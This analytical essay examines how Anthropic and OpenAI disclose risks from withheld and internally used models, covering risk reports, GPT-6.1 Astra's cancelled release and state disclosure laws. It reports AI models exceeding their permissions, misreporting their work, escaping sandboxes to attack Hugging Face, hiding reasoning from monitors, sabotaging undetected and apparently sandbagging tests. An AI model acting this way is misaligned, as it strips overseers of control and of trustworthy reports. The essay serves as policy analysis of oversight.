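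The formula is true by definition, as thezvi notes, but nobody can measure its terms well. It does show why the claim about covert capabilities matters so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of serious hidden misalignment and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If models were better at secrecy than Anthropic believes, both numbers would be too low. Raising them to 5% and 50% would make the risk 25 times as large, even if the potential harm stayed the same. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were wrong.

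Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the recent cybersecurity incidents, not to Model 2. It said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It may have taken this position because it still saw the incidents as honest mistakes, which its definition of misalignment excludes. After it withdrew that explanation in September, the incidents counted as direct evidence of misalignment, which weakened the case for "very low".

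thezvi agrees that "very low" was no longer credible, and would lean towards "medium". One of his reasons is that Anthropic separately rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone has introduced on purpose, as "low". The total can hardly be lower than one of its parts. He also cites Anthropic's decision to change its February rating to "low" retroactively, but this seems to concern a different risk. The change is in section 4 of the report, on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters, from May 2025 to April 2026. That gap is serious, but it has little to do with whether the models are misaligned.

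The new rating can be explained without Model 2. The unnamed research model in the July incidents was about as capable as Mythos 5, which fits Model 1 better than Model 2. The incidents still matter for Model 2 because they showed that Anthropic's tests and monitoring could miss severe misbehaviour for months. Those tests and monitoring are almost the only sources of evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

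### Redactions and outside review

The RSP allows Anthropic to remove material from the public version of a risk report for several reasons, including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason for it. Anthropic says its February report already did this. The reasons can be very general. In its April update on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic said only that the missing text would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix from the February report.

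The earlier policy gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance. For the August report, at least 200 employees must receive the full version, and the others get one with minimal redactions. Employees can object if they think the public version is misleading, but they are not independent of the company.

Outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decided that no model had crossed the threshold, so it needed no outside reviewer however much it redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, may also request a review but, according to thezvi, had not done so for this report.

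Anthropic changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the report's coverage date. It clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic's reasoning, that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, is sensible. But the same threshold triggers outside review, so the change also lets Anthropic automate more of its research before it must show the full report to anyone outside the company.

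Anthropic had shared more with a reviewer before. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of the February report with access to five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR its internal review, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research and the questions from a staff survey. With similar access, a reviewer could have checked whether CoBench supports Anthropic's judgement of Model 2.

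### When Anthropic must report on an internal model

The phrase "significantly more capable" in the RSP applies only to models that Anthropic releases to the public. The test for internal models is about risk, and Anthropic revised it between the version in force in February and the one in force in August.

| Rule | Version 3.0, from 24 February | Version 3.4, from 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Date up to which a risk report covers models | Publication date | Up to 30 days before publication |
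| A risk report must include an internal model if its risks go significantly beyond those of | Anthropic's public models | Models in an earlier risk report |
| A separate update is due within 30 days if the internal model's risks go significantly beyond those of | Anthropic's public models | All models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly |
| Internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Always included in a risk report | Always included in a risk report |

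The August report used the full 30 days, so Anthropic did not have to cover Opus 5, which it released on 24 July. It probably did have to cover Model 2, because the only earlier risk report was from February, before Mythos Preview, and Model 2 is far more capable than the models of that time. A separate update was less likely to be required, because Anthropic had published its analysis of Mythos 5 by June and could reasonably say that a "somewhat more capable" model did not add significantly to the risk.

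Like the comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, this rule can miss a series of small increases, because each may be too small to require its own update. The regular reports limit this problem because they use an older baseline.

The July version also counts only risks from high-stakes misalignment and automated research. An internal model would not meet the test just by being far better at hacking than its predecessors, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

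Another weakness is that the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model meets the test, not when staff begin to use it, and there is no deadline for that decision. If a model entered internal use on 1 March and Anthropic made its decision on 1 May, the public might learn nothing until 31 May.

### The February report and Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February, the day RSP version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic published its first risk report at about the same time. Critics soon asked whether the report should have mentioned Mythos Preview, since the report had to cover internal models that "could pose significant risks above and beyond" those of public models.

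The case for including it is fairly strong, because Anthropic already knew that the model's capabilities had grown sharply and later judged Mythos Preview riskier than any earlier model.

But the rule applied only once Anthropic had decided that the model posed such risks, and it may not have decided that by the model's first day of wider use. The most severe behaviour became known later. It is also unclear whether staff got access before or after the report appeared. Anthropic seems unlikely to have avoided the rule deliberately, because it could have removed all doubt by delaying access for a day.

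Anthropic's conduct can also be judged by whether it met the deadline for a separate update. The company published its system card and *Alignment Risk Update* on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. If it decided on 24 February that the model met the test, the update was due by 26 March and came 12 days late. The update was on time only if Anthropic decided on or after 8 March. Outsiders can't tell whether it was late without the date of the decision, and Anthropic does not appear to have answered the critics' question directly.

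Some critics also asked whether the launch would have broken the previous RSP. That policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the main misalignment risks of any model that crossed a threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", though it thought Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Mythos Preview would have made the judgement even harder. This difficulty is a reason to want a public explanation at the time, but it does not show that Anthropic broke the old policy.

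Under the current rules, a risk report would clearly not cover a model that entered internal use on the day of the report if the coverage date was earlier. Anthropic would then have to publish a separate update if it found that the risks were significantly higher, and would have to review the decision in its next risk report. This settles the ambiguity about timing in Anthropic's favour, but the date of any finding of significantly higher risks would matter most.

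### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Later documents have added little about Model 2. In the alignment summary of the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares the new model with Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but not with Model 2. The "Internal Model" in the November card is probably Model 4, so Anthropic may already have moved on to newer models for its own work.

Congress has also had trouble getting information about internal models. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the July incidents and received a reply on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not addressed his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. If Anthropic published that number for each model, along with how much staff had used the model, outsiders could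 begin to compare Model 2's record with Mythos 5's.

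## OpenAI's withheld models and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users about the work it had done. OpenAI withheld the model because of how it tended to behave, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. But OpenAI published far less about GPT-6.1 Astra's behavioural tendencies than Anthropic had about Mythos Preview's.

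The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and most of the detail comes from what Jain told the Journal. As Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the story, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had and had not done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Neither article names the evaluations or gives a score.

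### The trade-off between scope and persistence

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Suppose a user asks a model to update a sales report, and the model finds that it isn't allowed to open one of the files. A lazy model stops, even though the same figures are in another folder it may use. A persistent model looks in that folder, but if it has a poor sense of its limits, it may use a colleague's password instead. Training that rewards a finished report encourages both kinds of persistence unless the scoring distinguishes between them. Inaccurate reporting makes using the password worse, because a user who doesn't know about it can't do anything about it.

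Anthropic had faced a similar choice with Mythos 5. It dropped training tasks that taught limits, and it now thinks that was probably a mistake. OpenAI chose not to release its more persistent model, which looks like the better decision given what both companies had learned over the summer.

But GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released a month later, improved on both sides of the trade-off. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks in a test of command-line coding, compared with 21.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra was also more likely to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and the obstacles it met. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem may therefore have come from how OpenAI trained it, rather than being an unavoidable result of greater persistence.

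### No system card and no scores

OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or any test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated that card on 29 September, the day after the cancellation, to add an appendix on a new agent product, but the change log has no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra. Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is about Terra, also cover models on sale. OpenAI also seems not to have published a comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it sells under the same version number.

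Without the missing scores, readers can't tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra did than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0% on a test with difficult or impossible tasks, both without the safeguards used in production. If this was one of the two evaluations, GPT-6.1 Astra could have done worse by failing once or by failing half the time.

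The record of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is also disputed. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's filters and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. In its card, as amended on 9 September, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra would require knowing which tests OpenAI used as well as the scores.

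OpenAI could have supplied both without much extra work. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. It could have added a column for GPT-6.1 Astra six days later. Labelling the scores with the snapshot's date would largely address the objection that results from an unfinished model might mislead people about its successor.

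### What happened to the model afterwards

Jain's statement did not make clear whether OpenAI's staff would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. In remarks carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. OpenAI could therefore consider a model safe enough for internal use even if it did not meet the bar for release.

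The card for GPT-6 Astra describes the internal test for new Astra models. Since the summer, each model has had to pass alignment evaluations that can block its use, then complete a period of restricted deployment before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Whenever the model uses tools, software monitors its reasoning and actions and alerts people who can stop the work. These rules would cover GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI has not said publicly how far the model got through this process.

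On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, presumably including GPT-6.1 Astra. It said GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the incident. By mid-November it had resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

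On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the previous publicly available Astra model. According to the overview, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

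The new regression in honest reporting is awkward because this was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI may have found the new regression much smaller, cared more about scope, or lowered its standard. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would help readers tell these explanations apart. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so the similar scores on other tests are less reassuring than they look.

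The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". This sounds like a delay, but the press had reported a cancellation. Both could be true if GPT-6.2 Astra is a further-trained version of the same model, but OpenAI does not appear to have explained how the two models are related.

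### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has disclosed the most about its unreleased models after incidents. In July 2026, models it was testing, at least one of them unreleased, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI published a technical report alongside an independent investigation by METR, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

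The public has a detailed account of how the models behaved in one episode, including evidence from outside the company, but lacks what a system card would normally report, such as how often the unreleased model exceeded its instructions in everyday work or how it compared with released models. An incident report can't give a failure rate because it starts from a known failure.

OpenAI also believes, based on tests run after the incident, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. The claim is plausible, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Fable 5's filters and the attack by Mythos 5. But it mostly reassures customers, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI without those safeguards. The claim therefore also implies that OpenAI had protected its customers' sessions better than its own tests.

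OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These are sensible changes, but the monitoring depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests, and could sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught.

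In late September, OpenAI reported that its models had accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June, about three months earlier. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company also said that it might find more incidents as it reviewed how its newer models had acted in testing.

### A paused model and 722 manuscripts

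A July 2026 post by OpenAI concerns an unreleased model for long-horizon work, meaning tasks that take many steps. OpenAI had paused the model's internal use and later restored it, which is more than the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to restore it rested on OpenAI's own judgement, and because outsiders could not run the model, they cannot confirm that the later version behaves better in daily use.

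In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

The manuscripts are unusually good evidence of capability because outsiders can check a Lean proof without access to the model that wrote it, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. They are poor evidence of propensity because finished papers don't show how often the model's output included false claims of a proof, or how often the model took a shortcut it had been told to avoid. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra a week earlier for faults of this kind. To learn about such faults, a reader would also need the failed attempts and the model's own progress reports.

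### How the two companies' practices compare

| | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Model 2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for withholding | Hacking ability | Kept for internal use | Exceeding scope and misreporting work |
| Main document | System card and risk update | Risk report | Statement to the press |
| Main comparator | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Previous version |
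| Published scores | Many | A few | None found |
| Outside testing | Several testers, often of earlier versions | Required only "as appropriate" | None found |

OpenAI and Anthropic treat dangerous hacking ability differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has sold several models at this level with safeguards, including GPT-6 Astra and the inexpensive GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview.

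The difference has narrowed since Anthropic began selling a filtered version of its strongest model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme now gives approved users versions of its models that refuse fewer hacking requests, much as Anthropic gives vetted users Mythos. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that both companies and Google now keep their most cyber-capable configurations off general sale.

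Neither company's framework seems to have forced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra or Mythos Preview. Jain attributed OpenAI's choice to the company's own bar for alignment and, in the reported remarks, cited no threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic made a similar point about the RSP in a footnote. Both companies were more cautious than their rules required, but a company can drop voluntary caution more easily than a written rule.

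Anthropic and OpenAI also use comparisons in opposite directions. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 and 4.8 partly against a restricted model, so customers could not test the baseline. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against a model on sale, and later did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone can try GPT-6 Astra, though they can't repeat the tests OpenAI ran without safeguards. On this point OpenAI's practice is better for customers, because an error in a withheld model's assessment can't affect the case for a product unnoticed.

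OpenAI has been catching up in its documents for products. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had not provided the kind of alignment and welfare assessment he would expect from Anthropic. The September card for GPT-6 Astra has long sections on alignment and monitoring, including outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In the card's largest internal comparison, which simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

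OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress, but Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. No comparable outside assessment is available for GPT-6.1 Astra. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told reporters that the cancellation was a welcome sign, but that independent regulators should also verify safety.

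The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that a shelved model can't harm customers, so the effort of a full system card is better spent on models they will use. Publishing only a short statement also makes it easier to cancel a release. If developers had to publish 200 pages about an embarrassing failure every time they cancelled one, some would be more tempted to patch the model and ship it. OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews could justify publishing less detail if they reliably stop risky models from reaching wide internal use.

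Anthropic's approach is better justified when staff use the withheld model heavily. Such use revealed Mythos Preview's worst known behaviour. Publishing the tests and incidents let outsiders find weak points in Anthropic's reasoning, such as its reliance on the model being bad at keeping secrets, and warned other developers what their next models might do. But Anthropic has not kept to this standard, since it devoted only part of a risk report to Model 2.

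How much a developer discloses about a model should therefore depend more on how the developer uses it than on whether it is sold. If OpenAI deleted GPT-6.1 Astra or left it idle, its short statement lacked only the names and scores of the two failed evaluations. If hundreds of engineers still use the model, the public lacks most of the information it needs to judge the risk.

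## The dispute over whether keeping a model internal makes it safer

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what to do with their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote that many employees no longer believe their companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

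Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates, and her most alarming claims rest on them alone. They told her that internal models had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy monitors. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the risks. Mills does not say how many people hold each view, and some of her sources work outside the two companies, so her article can't show what most staff think. Inc. Russia notes that nobody can independently judge the scale of the danger while the models' characteristics stay secret.

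Published evidence makes the claim about hidden reasoning plausible. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade its monitors, could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. However, Mills's sources seem to describe models that mislead their monitors without being told to.

Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirms or denies what her sources said about the models.

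### The case for withholding

People who favour withholding worry mainly about misuse. A determined user can keep rewording a request until a model helps with a weapon, and the monitors may miss it. Withholding the model prevents customers from doing this. It also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same tools, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. According to Mills, some see a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics.

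Withholding a model may give defenders only a short head start. Anthropic sold a filtered version of a stronger model two months after withholding Mythos Preview, and OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, also with safeguards, in September. Even a short head start can help, because attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have patched everywhere, but it does little to protect software that its owners rarely update.

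### The case against

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that a model too poorly controlled for the public is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares keeping such a model internal to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is not safe to take to the park. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he writes, they can't be trusted to catch it corrupting the next model's training data.

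Patel overstates his case when he calls the problems of public release a subset of those a developer must solve before letting a model build its successor. There are fewer staff than customers, the company knows who its staff are, and hardly any of them are trying to extract a weapon design. A well-behaved model with weak defences against misuse could therefore be acceptable inside a company but unsafe outside it. Patel's argument is much stronger when a developer withholds a model because of how it tends to behave. A model that exceeds its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, still does so when used internally, where it may have access to training code and other models.

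Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and teach the model skills, such as making slides, that its own researchers may not need. This work slows AI research. The leading company may decide it will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. New models may also become unpopular if they replace workers, which would give companies another reason to keep them private. When progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in capability.

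Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses a METR chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, slightly more than the 4.2 points by which the Opus 4.8 card had put Mythos Preview above Opus 4.7. Brinton proposes that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. He thinks this would cost them little revenue and still let the United States keep its lead over China.

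Patel proposes a similar rule, under which a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Developers could add safeguards first and even make the public version refuse frontier AI research. That exception weakens the proposal because public use would reveal many of the model's general tendencies but not how it behaves when doing the work Patel fears most. The rule would therefore need to be combined with outside testing of the internal configuration.

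### Limits on training

Stopping training is the only proposal that would prevent all new internal risks, although existing models would still be in use. In Congress, Representative Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

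Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, is less convinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its pursuit of superintelligence encourages competitors to race.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes slowing development through legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Independent testers could block unsafe models, and a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version of this waiting period, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. To improve security and alignment, the company has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six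 weeks, to January. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

Fourteen days may be long enough to catch obvious faults, but Mythos Preview's record suggests that it is too short to find rare ones, because the model's worst behaviour emerged during weeks of wide internal use. A waiting period that prevents such use could delay finding rare faults, unless testers give the model similar work in a sealed environment.

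OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on common limits. He had called for coordinated limits in September, but Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, judged that the plan lacked specifics. On 22 November he suggested a way to measure them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best guide to general progress is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the score is:

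*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

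Small improvements can bring unexpected abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics appear below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could help produce a wave of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

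Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on standards for testing models before first use. Because the limit would apply during training, a company could not avoid it by keeping the finished model private.

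Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task. It also does not capture gains made after pretraining, including those from step-by-step reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score.

The omission of later training is the most serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The graph also shows further improvement from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model, which is useful information about a restricted model but does not show how the model behaves.

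Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome the limit but point out that Pachocki does not say who would enforce it. A company could also cheat. For example, a model built never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, however capable it was. An auditor would spot this trick easily, but subtler ones could be hard to detect.

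Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang", or progress that builds up unused. A company could obey the limit while discovering better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Someone could also steal those methods. Delaying a release has a similar effect, because finished models become more capable while the public sees nothing. They still think the extra time is probably worth it, and would prefer a rule that also restricts research into more efficient training.

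### Which risks withholding changes

| Risk | Effect of withholding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Lowers it | Customers can't reach the model |
| Copying by training another model on its answers | Lowers it | Competitors can't collect the answers |
| Theft of the weights | Mostly leaves it | The weights still sit on the developer's computers |
| Sabotage of research or training data | Leaves it | Staff can still give the model privileged work |
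| Faults that the developer misses | May raise it | Fewer outsiders can find them |
| Unseen acceleration of AI research | May raise it | The public can't see what the model can do |
| Unequal access to advanced AI | May raise it | The developer and its partners keep the benefits |

Withholding a model can somewhat reduce the risk of theft if the developer stores the weights in fewer places. It can also make attackers more interested in stealing the model, since they cannot legally buy access. The developer's security matters more than either effect.

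The risk that a model will commit sabotage depends on what staff let it do, whether or not it is on sale. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI now uses a system called Control Room to watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop dangerous ones. Such controls address a risk that remains when a model is withheld, though outsiders can't yet judge how well they work.

Releasing a model doesn't make access to it equal either. According to *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory used about 31 million tokens, while a customer on a $200-a-month plan could use roughly 3 million in the same time. The laboratory could therefore do about ten times as much work with the same model.

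### Marketing and computing power

Sceptics suspect that developers withhold models for commercial reasons. A model described as too dangerous to sell sounds powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears a distraction but also said the laboratories should be shut down if their models proved unsafe.

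Anthropic was going public in November, so it had an unusually strong interest in how investors saw it. Its prospectus listed existential risks to humanity among its risk factors. That may have made the technology sound impressive, but companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning Axios published its article. One morning's trading doesn't show that the article caused the fall, but it doesn't support the idea that such warnings raise a company's value either.

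Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, has complained that Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview lacked false-positive rates and baselines. The false-positive rate matters because a model that labeled all code as vulnerable would catch every real flaw, but engineers would still have to check all the code themselves. A baseline would show how many of the same flaws existing tools or human experts would have found.

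Her complaint is strongest against counts of flaws found and weaker against tests of exploitation, where an attack either works or fails. The Firefox tests also had a baseline, though only an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. These tests and the outside testers' results make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, but they don't show how much the model added to the tools attackers already had.

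The other commercial explanation is that the strongest models need so much computing power that a company would rather save it for its own staff. This fits Patel's account of the incentives but fits Project Glasswing less well, because Anthropic chose partners by the kind of work they did and limited them to defensive security. A company that was only short of computing power could have charged more or capped use. The later sale of Fable 5 doesn't show which explanation is right, since both Anthropic's filters and its supply of chips could have improved by then. The explanations can also all be true. Knowing when the filters were ready and when Anthropic had enough computing power would help to distinguish them.

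### What an alignment assessment should commit a developer to

A developer is not obliged to release a model because it does well in an alignment assessment. Mythos Preview did, but Anthropic withheld it because of how other people might misuse it. A developer that withholds a model for this reason should state the danger and the conditions for release, such as a filter that withstands a given amount of outside attack. Otherwise it can withhold the model indefinitely for reasons nobody can examine.

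A developer should not treat a good assessment as permission to give a model wide internal access. Wider access helped make Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models despite its better scores. A developer that grants more access should strengthen monitoring at the same time and report how much the model's use has grown.

When the assessment finds that a model behaves badly, the developer should limit its internal use according to the fault. For example, a model that exceeds its permissions should not hold passwords or train its successor, and one that misreports its work should not check other models for safety. Safety researchers may still have good reason to run such a model in isolation, because they need badly behaved models to study. If the model continues to do ordinary work, the developer should publish its failure rate, the kinds of work it does and the controls on it.

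Anthropic's reply to Axios commits it to something close to this, because a company that takes responsibility for its own use of a model can't treat withholding the model as sufficient. OpenAI could start by stating in one sentence whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed its checks for wide internal use.

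## What the law requires to be disclosed about unreleased models

No law requires OpenAI to tell the public whether its staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra. California requires the company to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and most of their provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three states, a developer must publish a report on each model when it deploys it, so what the public learns depends largely on what counts as deployment.

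### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn far more than that.

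The text of the law, which a database of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains four duties that can apply to an unreleased model:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models.
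- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
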